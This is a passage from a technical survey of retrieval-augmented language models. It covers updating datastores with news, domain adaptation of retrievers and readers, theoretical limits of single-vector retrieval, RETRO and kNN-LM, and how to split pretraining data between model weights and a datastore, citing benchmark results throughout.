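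News is a harder case because new articles accumulate alongside old ones. For *StreamingQA*, Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022) collected 11 million news articles from 2007 to 2020 and wrote or generated dated questions. They trained the retriever and the original readers only on pre-2020 material. Then they added the 2020 articles to the datastore quarter by quarter and compared three readers: one left unchanged, one trained further on each month's articles, and one retrained on everything up to the end of 2020.

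The table shows F1 for Fusion-in-Decoder on questions about events from the previous month.

| Datastore | Reader | Generated questions | Human-written questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter behind | Original | 34.1 | 22.9 |
| Up to date | Original | 56.5 | 38.2 |
| Up to date | Updated monthly | 58.2 | 40.9 |
| Up to date | Retrained on all articles | 57.5 | 39.7 |

Adding the articles gains 15 to 22 points, and updating the reader each month gains another 2 or 3. Each monthly update takes 95% fewer training steps than training the language model from scratch. Monthly updates didn't help a RAG-style reader, but full retraining improved it by 2 to 3 points.

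The original reader reads new articles almost as well as the updated one. When Liška and colleagues gave both versions of Fusion-in-Decoder the correct article, the monthly updates added only about half a point. With retrieved articles, on all the 2020 questions about recent events, the updates added 1.6 points on generated questions and 3.3 on written ones. Updating the reader therefore seems to help mainly by making up for failed searches.

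The reader's knowledge is most useful for names that are often in the news. As names become more frequent, the retriever gets slightly worse at ranking the right article first, probably because many similar articles mention them, while the reader improves because it has seen them more often in training. For rare names, a new index helps more than the reader's knowledge does. This suggests updating the reader for prominent facts, such as the prime minister's name, and relying on the datastore for obscure ones.

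### Old passages that stay in the datastore

Izacard and colleagues replaced their entire copy of Wikipedia, which removes most outdated statements. A company that adds each day's news to an archive can't discard the old articles, because users also ask about the past. In our example, the archive would hold years of articles calling Keir Starmer the prime minister and only a few weeks of articles about Andy Burnham.

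Liška and colleagues found that a retriever without dates often returns old articles. They put the current date before each question and the publication date before each article, and trained the retriever on the dated text. For questions about recent events, the median gap between the dates of the retrieved and correct articles fell from 1,101 days to 41. Recall@20 rose from 43% to 57%.

Dates didn't improve retrieval for questions about the past. Many of those questions contain a second time reference, such as "13 years ago", and the retriever may have confused it with the date of the question. *It's About Time* (2024) points out that Atlas ignores the time a question refers to, and adds a retrieval method that accounts for it. The method should work with any retriever that ranks documents by a numerical score.

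Better ranking matters because a reader may not answer from the newer of two conflicting passages. Chen and colleagues' reader tended to give the old answer when the passages were evenly split. Liška and colleagues didn't test this kind of conflict, but they mention the number of seasons of *Game of Thrones* as an example of a fact that articles would state differently.

Current chat models may ignore new text less often than this reader did, since they nearly always followed a single false sentence in Jeripity Venkata's tests. Such a model should answer "Burnham" when given a new article, but it could just as easily answer "Starmer" when given an old one. The choice of passage then matters more than the reader's memory. Those tests used only one sentence at a time, so they don't show what a model would do if given both articles.

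### Moving to a new domain

Both the retriever and the reader can fail in a new domain. In *To Adapt or to Annotate*, Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2023) trained a Fusion-in-Decoder reader on questions about Wikipedia and tested it on seven other datasets. The table compares it with readers trained on each target dataset, all of which received 100 passages from BM25. The table's dense retriever is by Karpukhin and colleagues.

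| Dataset | Source of the text | BM25, recall@100 | Dense retriever, recall@100 | Wikipedia-trained reader, F1 | Reader trained on the dataset, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar-S | Stack Overflow | 83.1 | 50.4 | 11.1 | 61.8 |
| CliCR | PubMed | 45.1 | 23.9 | 6.1 | 34.5 |
| BioASQ | PubMed | 62.1 | 50.4 | 38.9 | 55.9 |
| Quasar-T | Reddit | 70.5 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 54.5 |
| SearchQA | Wikipedia | 70.8 | 63.0 | 34.6 | 60.3 |

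On Quasar-S, which asks about software, BM25 found a passage containing the answer for 83.1% of the questions, but the Wikipedia-trained reader had an F1 of only 11.1. Dua and colleagues examined 50 such failures from each dataset. In about 65% of them, the passage contained the right word without answering the question. One question asked for the name of the president's office in the White House, and the retrieved passage mentioned the Oval Office only as one end of a tunnel.

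Coincidental matches can't explain most of the failure on Quasar-S, though. The reader trained on that dataset received passages from the same BM25 search and reached 61.8, so the passages must have been more useful than the error analysis suggests, unless the reader had memorised common answers. Without a closed-book version of the same reader, it is hard to tell how much the passages and memorisation each contributed.

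Spider, one of the dense retrievers, was the best retriever on the original Wikipedia questions but found answers 28 points less often than BM25 on both Quasar-S and Quasar-T. It favoured short passages when the collection mixed different lengths, and excluding passages under 50 words fixed this on the original questions. It also made mistakes when a word's meaning changed between domains. In a question about Indian nuclear power, "plants" means power stations, but in PubMed the word usually refers to living things.

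Dua and colleagues devised a test that uses about 100 labelled examples to find out how much adaptation a new domain needs. It checks whether the retriever's scores clearly favour the right passages or are spread almost evenly, and whether the reader's probabilities distinguish between possible answers. If only the retriever or only the reader does poorly, automatically generated training questions should help. If both do poorly, the developer needs examples from the domain.

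The results mostly agreed with this. Generated questions raised F1 by about 8.5 points where one part had shifted, but by only 3.5 where both had. In those cases, a method using eight real examples raised F1 by 12.1 points. Guided by the examples, a large language model wrote sentences about thousands of passages from the new domain, and the reader and retriever could then be trained on those sentences. The test may miss differences that matter, because it classed SearchQA as not shifted at all, although training on SearchQA raised the reader's F1 from 34.6 to 60.3.

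Dua and colleagues also asked the language model, which had 540 billion parameters, to answer without any passages. On SearchQA and Quasar-T, which consist largely of trivia, its F1 was 61.5 and 55.3, compared with 37.6 and 45.8 for the adapted retrieval system. On the specialist datasets Quasar-S and CliCR, the adapted system scored about 10 points higher than the language model, even though its retriever and reader together had fewer than a billion parameters. A model's memory can therefore work well on new questions about widely known facts, but it works much less well than retrieval on questions that need specialist documents.

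### Adapting the passage vectors

Retraining only a dense retriever's question network may not be enough for a new domain. RAG's fixed passage vectors work for Wikipedia because the passage network was already trained on it. In *Improving the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Models* (2023), Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and colleagues trained the question and passage networks together with the reader and kept recomputing the passage vectors in the background.

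They also added a task that resembles REALM's gap-filling:

1. The system receives a statement from the domain, such as a sentence from the abstract of a research paper.
2. The retriever uses it to find related passages. The datastore doesn't contain the statement itself.
3. The reader sees only the passages and tries to reproduce the statement.

The table gives exact match (EM) and recall@20.

| What they trained | COVID-19 papers, EM | COVID-19, recall@20 | News, EM | News, recall@20 | Conversations, EM | Conversations, recall@20 |
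|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the new domain | 0.0 | 15.7 | 4.3 | 30.3 | 5.5 | 20.0 |
| Reader and question network | 3.0 | 18.4 | 7.3 | 34.6 | 12.1 | 32.1 |
| Reader and both networks | 8.1 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 41.2 | 24.3 | 55.6 |
| Reader and both networks, with the extra task | 8.3 | 31.2 | 14.1 | 51.0 | 26.0 | 58.8 |

Training the passage network doubles exact match on conversations and raises recall by 23.5 points. The gain on news is much smaller unless training includes the extra task. On COVID-19 papers, where all the training questions were machine-generated, even the best system scores only 8.3%.

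Developers could also adapt the retriever first, using labelled passages, and then train the rest of the system with fixed passage vectors. Siriwardhana and colleagues found this less effective in all three domains. On conversations, it reached 15.8%, compared with 26.0% for joint training with the extra task. But joint training recomputes the passage vectors, which takes a lot of computation for large datastores, and the datastores in this study had only 85,000 to 250,000 passages.

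Zhang and colleagues' biomedical results on RobustQA also favour training in the target domain, which helped far more than Corpus-Invariant Tuning.

### Retrievers also depend on what they trained on

A system that leaves facts in the datastore still relies on learned weights to find them. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) with EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", built from 24 types of fact. Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, trained on Natural Questions, had a recall@20 of 49.7%, compared with 72.0% for BM25.

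The dense retriever did well on famous subjects and much worse on rare ones. It also did better on people and things that had appeared in its training questions. BM25's performance depended much less on fame, since it can match an unusual word like "Furset" without having seen it before.

Sciavolino and colleagues then trained the dense retriever on questions about birthplaces, using training and test facts that had no words in common. The table shows recall@20.

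| Retriever | Birthplace questions | All EntityQuestions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, trained on Natural Questions | 25.4 | 49.7 | 80.1 |
| Same retriever, then trained on birthplaces | 74.3 | 56.2 | 62.8 |
| Same retriever, then trained on both together | 52.0 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| BM25 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 64.4 |

Training the retriever on birthplace questions almost closed its gap with BM25 on those questions. It had never seen the names of the people in the test questions during training, so it must have learned something general about finding birthplaces. But it improved only slightly on EntityQuestions as a whole and lost 17.3 points on Natural Questions. Like a reader, a retriever can get worse at what it learned earlier when it is trained on something new.

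In a separate run, training only the question network raised birthplace recall to 45.4%, while training only the passage network raised it to 72.8%. The original passage network had placed the birthplace passages close together, so no change to the question vector could separate them well. This may also explain why Siriwardhana and colleagues gained so much from updating the passage vectors.

A developer can also combine word matching with learned vectors. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) describes a dense retriever that learns to imitate word matching. Joining its vectors to those of an ordinary dense retriever raised recall@20 on EntityQuestions from 56.6% to 74.0%, compared with 70.8% for BM25 alone. These figures average over questions, not types of fact. Combining BM25's results with the ordinary dense retriever's gave 73.3%, so most of the benefit doesn't require the new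 method.

### How far newer retrievers have closed the gap

*BEIR* (2021) tests retrievers on 18 datasets, most of them outside the retrievers' training domain. It measures nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The dense retriever TAS-B was trained on MS MARCO, a web-search dataset, and scored 0.408 on it, while BM25 scored 0.228. Across the 18 datasets, TAS-B averaged 2.8% below BM25 in relative terms, and Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever averaged 47.7% below.

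Part of BM25's lead came from how the test documents were labelled. Annotators usually judge only the documents that existing search systems have found, and any other document counts as irrelevant. Many of those systems match words, which favours BM25. In one set of COVID-19 questions, 14.4% of the top ten results from the dense retriever ANCE had not been judged, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. After the missing judgments were filled in, ANCE's score rose from 0.654 to 0.735, while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668.

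In the most reliable approach, BM25 found 100 candidates and a neural model reordered them by reading each one together with the question. This averaged 11% above BM25 alone and beat it on 16 of the 18 datasets. It took about 450 milliseconds per query, compared with 14 for TAS-B.

Newer dense retrievers use large language models to produce their vectors, and these retrievers now lead the BEIR rankings, according to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026). *Retrieval Capabilities of Large Language Models Scale with Pretraining FLOPs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that larger models do better on BEIR without training on its domains, even when the vectors stay the same length.

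The advantage of dense retrievers over BM25 still depends on the domain. *RARE* (2026) measures how much of the required information is in the top ten results. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large beat BM25 by 28 points on general Wikipedia text, but by 12 on legal text, 8 on finance and 6 on patents. The paper links the smaller gains to the high similarity between documents in those fields. Unfamiliar vocabulary could also contribute, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

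Li and colleagues tested current open models on 30 datasets and found that retrievers specialised for complex reasoning often did worse on other tasks. Newer dense retrievers handled spelling mistakes better than older ones but were still sensitive to synonyms. This is surprising because the main advantage of a dense retriever is supposed to be matching different words with the same meaning.

These results don't show that modern retrievers generalise to unfamiliar domains. Pretraining on a large part of the web probably includes legal, financial and medical text, so broader training may have left fewer domains unfamiliar. That is useful in practice but wouldn't help with a company's private terminology.

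### A limit on single vectors

More training can't remove every weakness of dense retrieval. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a retriever with one vector per document can't return every possible combination of documents unless its vectors are long enough. Let n be the number of documents, k the number that a question should retrieve, and d the length of the vectors. Suppose every relevant document must score at least 2γ higher than every irrelevant one. Then

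C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The argument has four steps:

1. Each set of k documents needs its own question vector, which scores those documents above all others. All vectors have length 1.
2. For any two different sets, some document belongs only to the first and another only to the second. The two question vectors must rank this pair in opposite orders, which forces them to be at least 2γ apart.
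3. Balls of radius γ around the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the small balls can fit.

With 10 million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound requires 14 dimensions for every possible pair of documents, 521 for every set of 100, and 4,257 for every set of 1,000. The longest vectors in current research have about 4,096 dimensions.

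In practice, the requirement is much higher. Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly on the test data, without any language model, and increased the number of documents until some pairs could no longer be retrieved. Extrapolating from small collections, they estimate that 768 dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair from a collection of up to about 1.7 million documents. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever uses 768 dimensions for 21 million passages, so by this estimate no question could retrieve certain pairs of passages together as the top two results.

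This hardly matters for a question about one fact, because the system needs only one or two suitable passages and many different ones may work. It matters more for requests that combine unrelated conditions, such as "novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand", because these can require almost any set of documents.

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a simple test in which retrievers search 50,000 short descriptions of people to answer questions such as who likes a certain food. Two descriptions answer each question. The best single-vector retrievers struggled to reach a recall@100 of 20%, while BM25 was almost perfect. Training on similar examples barely helped, so an unfamiliar domain wasn't the main problem.

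The theorem doesn't fully explain this failure either. All the answers come from 46 of the descriptions, and optimised vectors with 12 dimensions can represent every pair of them. The retrievers had 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions and still couldn't solve a version of the task with only those 46. Something about how these models learn to encode text must also contribute.

BM25 isn't a general solution. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the dense retriever Qwen3's fell by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 original descriptions at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. A language model can therefore make up for a weak ranking when the candidates fit in its input, but it can't read millions of documents for every question.

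### Which part fails and what helps

| Shift | What fails | What helped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar parts | Closed-book recall, and the reader more than the retriever | Reading many passages together: about 10 points more exact match than RAG | Liu and colleagues |
| A fact differs between two copies of Wikipedia | Closed-book recall, and to a lesser extent the outdated reader | Replacing the index: correct 2020 answers rose from 1.5% to 53.1% | Izacard and colleagues |
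| New events in a growing news archive | The old datastore, then the retriever | Adding articles: 15 to 22 points of F1. Adding dates: 14 points of recall@20 | Liška and colleagues |
| New domain, with suitable passages found | The reader | Training the reader on the domain: F1 on Quasar-S rose from 11.1 to 61.8 | Dua and colleagues |
| New domain, with suitable passages missed | The dense retriever, especially its passage vectors | Training both of its networks with the reader: recall@20 on conversations rose from 32.1% to 55.6% | Siriwardhana and colleagues |
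| Rare names | The dense retriever | Adding learned word matching: recall@20 rose from 56.6% to 74.0% | *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* |
| Arbitrary combinations of documents | Single-vector retrieval | BM25 if the wording matches, or a language model that reads every candidate | Weller and colleagues |

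## Dividing a pretraining corpus between weights and datastore

Most of the systems so far start from a pretrained language model, so its developers had already decided which text went into the weights. A developer who pretrains a model from scratch can choose for each document whether to train on it, put it in the datastore, or do both. Several experiments have found that doing both helps, even though the model then looks up text that it has already learned, but it's less clear why.

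### Looking up text the model has already seen

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, attached a nearest-neighbour search, like the one that Memory Decoder imitates, to a finished language model and called the result kNN-LM. The system mixes the next-token probabilities from the k most similar positions in the corpus with the model's own:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

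Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the search.

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, letting a model search its own training text lowered its perplexity by 2.9 points to 15.79 without further training. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each correct token. A model with a perplexity of 20 predicts as well as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

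Part of this gain has little to do with finding facts. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations of the text recovers 55% of the gain without retrieval. Approximate search also worked better than exact search, which suggests that the search doesn't help mainly by finding one particular sentence. Researchers still build on nearest neighbor language models. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) describes versions of Memory Decoder with up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens.

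Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues moved retrieval inside the network with RETRO, which they introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021). It works on chunks of 64 tokens:

1. The system converts the chunk it has just finished into a vector.
2. It finds the most similar chunks in the datastore and fetches each one together with the chunk that followed it.
3. An encoder processes the fetched text.
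4. As the model writes its next chunk, extra layers let it attend to the encoded text. These layers perform what the paper calls chunked cross-attention.

RETRO had 4% as many parameters as GPT-3 but predicted text about as well, using a datastore of up to 1.75 trillion tokens. A datastore seemed able to replace most of a model's weights.

### How much of the gain is copying

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, examined where this gain comes from. They trained their own RETRO with 425 million parameters on a collection of 52 billion tokens. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, 42% on code, and only 3% on Wikipedia.

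They then sorted the test tokens by how many consecutive tokens, up to and including the token itself, also appeared in a retrieved chunk. Suppose the test text reads "Prime Minister Andy Burnham" and a retrieved chunk contains "Minister Andy Burnham" without "Prime" before it. If each word is one token, "Burnham" has an overlap of three. At an overlap of five, the loss was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. On tokens with no overlap, retrieval made predictions slightly worse on average. Nearly all of RETRO's gain therefore came from tokens that it could copy.

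This matters less for question answering than for the claim that a datastore can replace weights. In question answering, a reader is supposed to copy an answer such as "Burnham" from a relevant passage, though this test would count that as overlap. But if much of the gain comes from repeated code and near-duplicate web pages, RETRO's 4% overstates how many parameters a datastore can save. The test is also limited because Norlund and colleagues had about 2.5% as much data as the original, and their model without retrieval was the same network with the retrieval layers removed.

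Shao, He and colleagues (2024) report similar evidence in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. When they removed every retrieved document that shared eight consecutive words with the text to be predicted, much, but not all, of the improvement in predicting text disappeared. The same kind of filter hardly changed accuracy on Natural Questions.

RETRO-style models can also gain something when the domain changes. Rashiti, Karunaratne and colleagues (2024), in *RETRO-LI*, trained a small model of this kind on Wikipedia text, then gave it datastores from seven other sources, including news and legal contracts, without training it further. Perplexity was 2% to 9% lower than for a model without retrieval. They credit the retrieved text, but 44% to 88% of the improvement remained when they supplied none, so a good deal of it must come from the extra layers or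 how those layers were trained.

On Reuters news, for example, perplexity was 168.9 without retrieval, 155.1 with the extra layers but no retrieved text, and 153.2 with both. Fine-tuning reduced perplexity far more, to 29.6 for the model without retrieval and 31.9 for the model with it.

### Why use a passage you have learned?

RETRO trains on the same corpus that it searches. The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho explains why this is puzzling in a blog post, *A random thought on retrieval-augmented generation*. Let D be the whole corpus and θ the model's weights. To teach the model to use retrieval, a developer would maximise this quantity over every text x in D:

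log p_θ(rest of x | beginning of x, passages retrieved from D)

But training also compresses D into θ. The information the model needs is then in both the passages and the weights, and the objective does not favour the passages. The same ambiguity arose for a single fact in the prime minister question, but here it applies to every sentence in the corpus.

Cho's remedy is to split the pretraining corpus D into two parts that share no text, train on one part, and retrieve from the other. The model then has to use the retrieved passages for anything that only the second part contains. But the split shrinks the training set, and Cho doesn't know how much training text a developer can give up. And if the retriever misses something that is only in the second part, the model has no other way to get it.

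In practice the ambiguity may be milder than the formula suggests. Pretraining often covers a web page only once, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored much less about facts that appeared 100 times in training than about those that appeared 1,000 times. A retrieved passage can therefore still help with a fact that the model was trained on but barely learned. Dividing the corpus by document also leaves many facts in both parts. For example, thousands of web pages name Keir Starmer as prime minister, and some would end up in each part.

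### A scaling law for the split

Singh, Yu and colleagues measured the effect of such splits in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They pretrained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. They built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same corpus, using either text the model had trained on or held-out text. At test time, a frozen retriever added five passages to each question. The models never trained with retrieved passages, so the experiment tests how to divide the data but not Cho's training objective.

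Their main measure is the perplexity of the right answer, averaged over its characters. Across nine question sets, they fitted this formula, with N, D and R in billions:

L = A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) + L₀ − C·N^(−δ) · (D/10N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

- A·N^(−α) is the part of the loss due to the model's limited size. It shrinks as the number of parameters N grows.
- B·D^(−β) is the part due to limited training. It shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows.
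- L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- The product after the minus sign is the improvement from retrieval. C sets its overall size.
- N^(−δ) makes the improvement depend on model size. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more.
- (D/10N)^(−ζ) makes it depend on training tokens per parameter. If ζ is positive, retrieval helps less the longer a model of a given size has trained.
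- log(1 + ηR) makes it grow with the number of tokens R in the datastore, quickly at first and then slowly.

For Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. With the same datastore and the same number of training tokens per parameter, the smallest model gains about 16 times (100^0.604) as much as the largest. Going from 10 to 100 training tokens per parameter reduces the gain by 45%. Both δ and ζ are positive on seven of the nine question sets and negative on the other two, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA.

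The formula had an average error of 6.3% on combinations of N and D that weren't used to fit it, compared with 7.0% for a simpler version in which retrieval helps every model equally. The benefit of retrieval does seem to depend on model size and training, but accounting for this improves the predictions only modestly.

Small datastores gave most of the benefit. With one datastore token per parameter, the median improvement was 91% of the largest improvement Singh and colleagues observed. They couldn't tell how small a datastore can be and still help, because for every question set, η hit the highest value they allowed.

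These gains probably don't come mainly from looking up facts. A billion tokens of randomly chosen web text can't contain the answers to most obscure questions. Singh and colleagues read the passages and found that they were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Exact-match error hardly changed on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. A passage on the right topic can make the right answer more probable without making it the answer the model gives.

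### How much pretraining a datastore can replace

For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text from the training set gave 72% to 92% of the median improvement from retrieving held-out text. The gap was largest for lightly trained models and mostly approached zero with more training.

So retrieval can help a model use information already in its training data. But both datastores came from the same web corpus, and a held-out page may well repeat facts from the training pages. The experiment therefore doesn't show that new text adds little when a fact has changed. In August 2026, a datastore of the model's old training text would still name Starmer.

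Singh and colleagues also calculated how many extra pretraining tokens would bring the same improvement as retrieval. If D_eff is the amount of training that a model without retrieval would need to match the one with it, then each datastore token replaces

σ = (D_eff − D) / R

pretraining tokens. Say a billion-parameter model has trained on 20 billion tokens, and a datastore of 1 billion makes it as good as if it had trained on 24 billion. Then σ is 4.

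Retrieval began to replace pretraining efficiently at about 5 training tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4). Below that ratio, a model learns so much from each additional training token that training on the text works better than putting it in the datastore. Above it, additional training helps less and less, so each datastore token replaces several training tokens. The improvement from retrieval can still be small, because a well-trained model has less left to gain.

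This threshold is an average over very different tasks. At about 100 training tokens per parameter, σ was 11 on the harder set of ARC science questions, 1,951 on CommonsenseQA and −10 on OpenBookQA. Current models are also trained on far more tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, while the highest ratio in this study was 150. Such models are well past the threshold, but we can't tell from this study how much they would gain.

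The calculation also leaves out the computation used to answer questions. Five passages nearly fill these models' input. By Singh and colleagues' estimates, the 3-billion-parameter model would have used as much computation on retrieval after about 45 million questions as on its longest training run.

### More probable answers, or more correct ones

When gains are measured by accuracy, small models no longer benefit most from retrieval. On all six multiple-choice sets where Singh and colleagues could fit the formula to accuracy, larger models and models with more training per parameter gained more.

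Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.002. A passage on the topic raises these to 0.004 and 0.008. The right answer is now four times as probable, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A large model starts at 0.010 for the right answer and 0.012 for the wrong one, and the passage changes these to 0.015 and 0.010. The right answer is only 1.5 times as probable as before, but now the model chooses it.

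The data fit this account. The reversal already appears when Singh and colleagues compare the right answer's probability with those of the other choices, before they check which is highest. A small model can apparently pick up a passage's vocabulary even when it can't identify which answer the passage supports. Small models also start with higher perplexity, which leaves more room for it to fall.

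For a developer who needs correct answers, accuracy is the better guide, and it supports pairing a datastore with a capable reader. But Singh and colleagues tested only one retriever, always with five passages, and no model above 3 billion parameters. When they put the right answer into the search query to imitate a much better retriever, results on knowledge questions improved modestly and the overall pattern stayed the same.

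### Datastores of a trillion tokens

Shao and colleagues built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other sources. For each question, they gave the top three passages to already trained models from several families. The table shows accuracy for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and MedQA consists of questions from medical exams.

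| Datastore | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 26.6 | 45.8 | 36.6 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 72.6 | 34.6 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
| All 1.4 trillion tokens | 77.0 | 34.6 | 49.3 | 39.4 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions kept rising as the datastore grew, with no obvious limit. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, the model with retrieval beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without retrieval on both datasets.

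Logarithmic growth can produce both this result and the finding that one token per parameter gives 91% of the benefit, although the two seem to conflict. Shao and colleagues plot datastore size on a logarithmic scale, where slow logarithmic growth looks like a steady climb. Extended far beyond its data, the formula above predicts that a 1,400-fold increase in text, from 1 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens, would make the gain from retrieval about 50% larger, which is still a worthwhile improvement.

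The kind of text can matter more than the amount. On Natural Questions, Wikipedia alone did as well as the whole datastore, because the reference answers come from Wikipedia. But a developer usually can't know in advance which source the questions will need, and the whole datastore did about as well as the best single source on all four sets.

Shao and colleagues also found that models with retrieval outperformed models without it at the same training computation, because indexing text takes less computation than training on it. Whether indexing takes less depends on the retriever. By the usual estimates, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and computing passage vectors takes about 2. With their 177-million-parameter retriever, indexing a token takes about 1/120 as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. With the 8-billion-parameter retriever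 that Singh and colleagues used, indexing a token takes 2.7 times as much computation as training a 1-billion-parameter model on it.

With retrieval, the Pythia models did about as well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions as the OLMo models for the same amount of computation, although Pythia had trained on less and poorer text. On MMLU and MedQA, Pythia stayed close to random guessing even with retrieval, while OLMo improved. Models seem to learn early and easily to copy a fact from a passage, but using a passage to reason takes a better model.

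### Searching the pretraining data again

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, pretrained five models and let each search the collection it had trained on. They fitted a curve of MMLU accuracy against training computation and used it to estimate how much more computation a model without retrieval would need to match the score reached with retrieval.

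| Training computation, operations | MMLU without retrieval, % | With retrieval, % | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 times |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 times |

On average, adding retrieval helped about as much as a fivefold increase in training, but the benefit fell as the models grew. The last figure is the least certain because it is extrapolated well beyond the largest model trained.

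The gain isn't explained by leaked test questions or by text the models weren't trained on. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU in their pretraining data, but removing the overlapping documents hardly changed the improvement. A datastore limited to roughly the text each model was trained on did about as well on MMLU as the full collection.

More surprisingly, retrieval helped more on science and mathematics questions than on humanities questions. Fang and colleagues suggest that a longer input, besides supplying facts, may give the model more room to process a question. In a similar but less controlled comparison, *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports that retrieving from a reasoning corpus helped on mathematics and coding tests even though the model had probably trained on similar material.

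On SimpleQA, which tests rare facts, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of questions correctly on its own and 74.0% when it could search this collection and a second model reordered the results. Fang and colleagues note that SimpleQA depends heavily on Wikipedia, which their datastore included in full. That probably explains much of the contrast with Singh and colleagues, whose datastore of random web text hardly changed exact match on the same questions.

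### Replacing facts with lookups during pretraining

A model that has trained on a fact and can also look it up may still answer from memory. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, try to keep the fact out of the weights from the start. They split each sentence instead of splitting the corpus by document:

1. An annotating model reads the pretraining text and marks simple facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a value, such as United Kingdom, prime minister, Keir Starmer.
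2. It copies each fact into a database and inserts a lookup into the text just before the value.
3. The new model trains on this text, but the value that the lookup returns doesn't count towards the loss.
4. In use, the model writes the entity and relation, the database returns the value, and the model continues writing.

The loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_t m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The mask m_t is 0 for the returned value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 everywhere else. After the lookup, the sentence continues with "Keir Starmer", and those words do count. But the model can copy them from the returned value, so it gains little by memorising them.

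Zhao and colleagues applied this to about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and got a database of 54.6 million facts. The table compares models on three tests. FactScore measures the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a factual sentence whose end is missing. The PopQA questions used here cover rarely viewed subjects.

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
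|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| 382 million parameters, with lookups | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The small model comes close to Llama 2, which is 18 times its size, on two tests and scores far higher on PopQA. This agrees with Houliston and colleagues' theorem that a model with a database doesn't have to grow with the number of facts. But Llama 2 had no database, and Zhao and colleagues made the small model perform a lookup at the missing word in T-REx, so it didn't have to decide when to look something up.

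Conventional retrieval is a fairer comparison. An ordinary 355-million-parameter GPT-2 with Wikipedia passages in its input scored 75.8 on T-REx, compared with 58.7 for a lookup model of the same size. T-REx sentences come from Wikipedia, so a search can often find the exact sentence. The lookup model scored higher on PopQA (52.0 to 37.5) and FactScore (23.9 to 20.1).

### Changing and deleting facts

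To update the prime minister, a developer would replace Starmer with Burnham in the database and change any related entries, such as Burnham's current post. Zhao and colleagues tested updates with questions that combine several facts, some of which they had changed. Their 382-million-parameter model answered 69.6% of the questions correctly according to the new facts, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier method, which used a 7-billion-parameter model. They supplied a correct and complete database of the changed facts, so 69.6% is an upper bound on the model's accuracy with an automatically built database.

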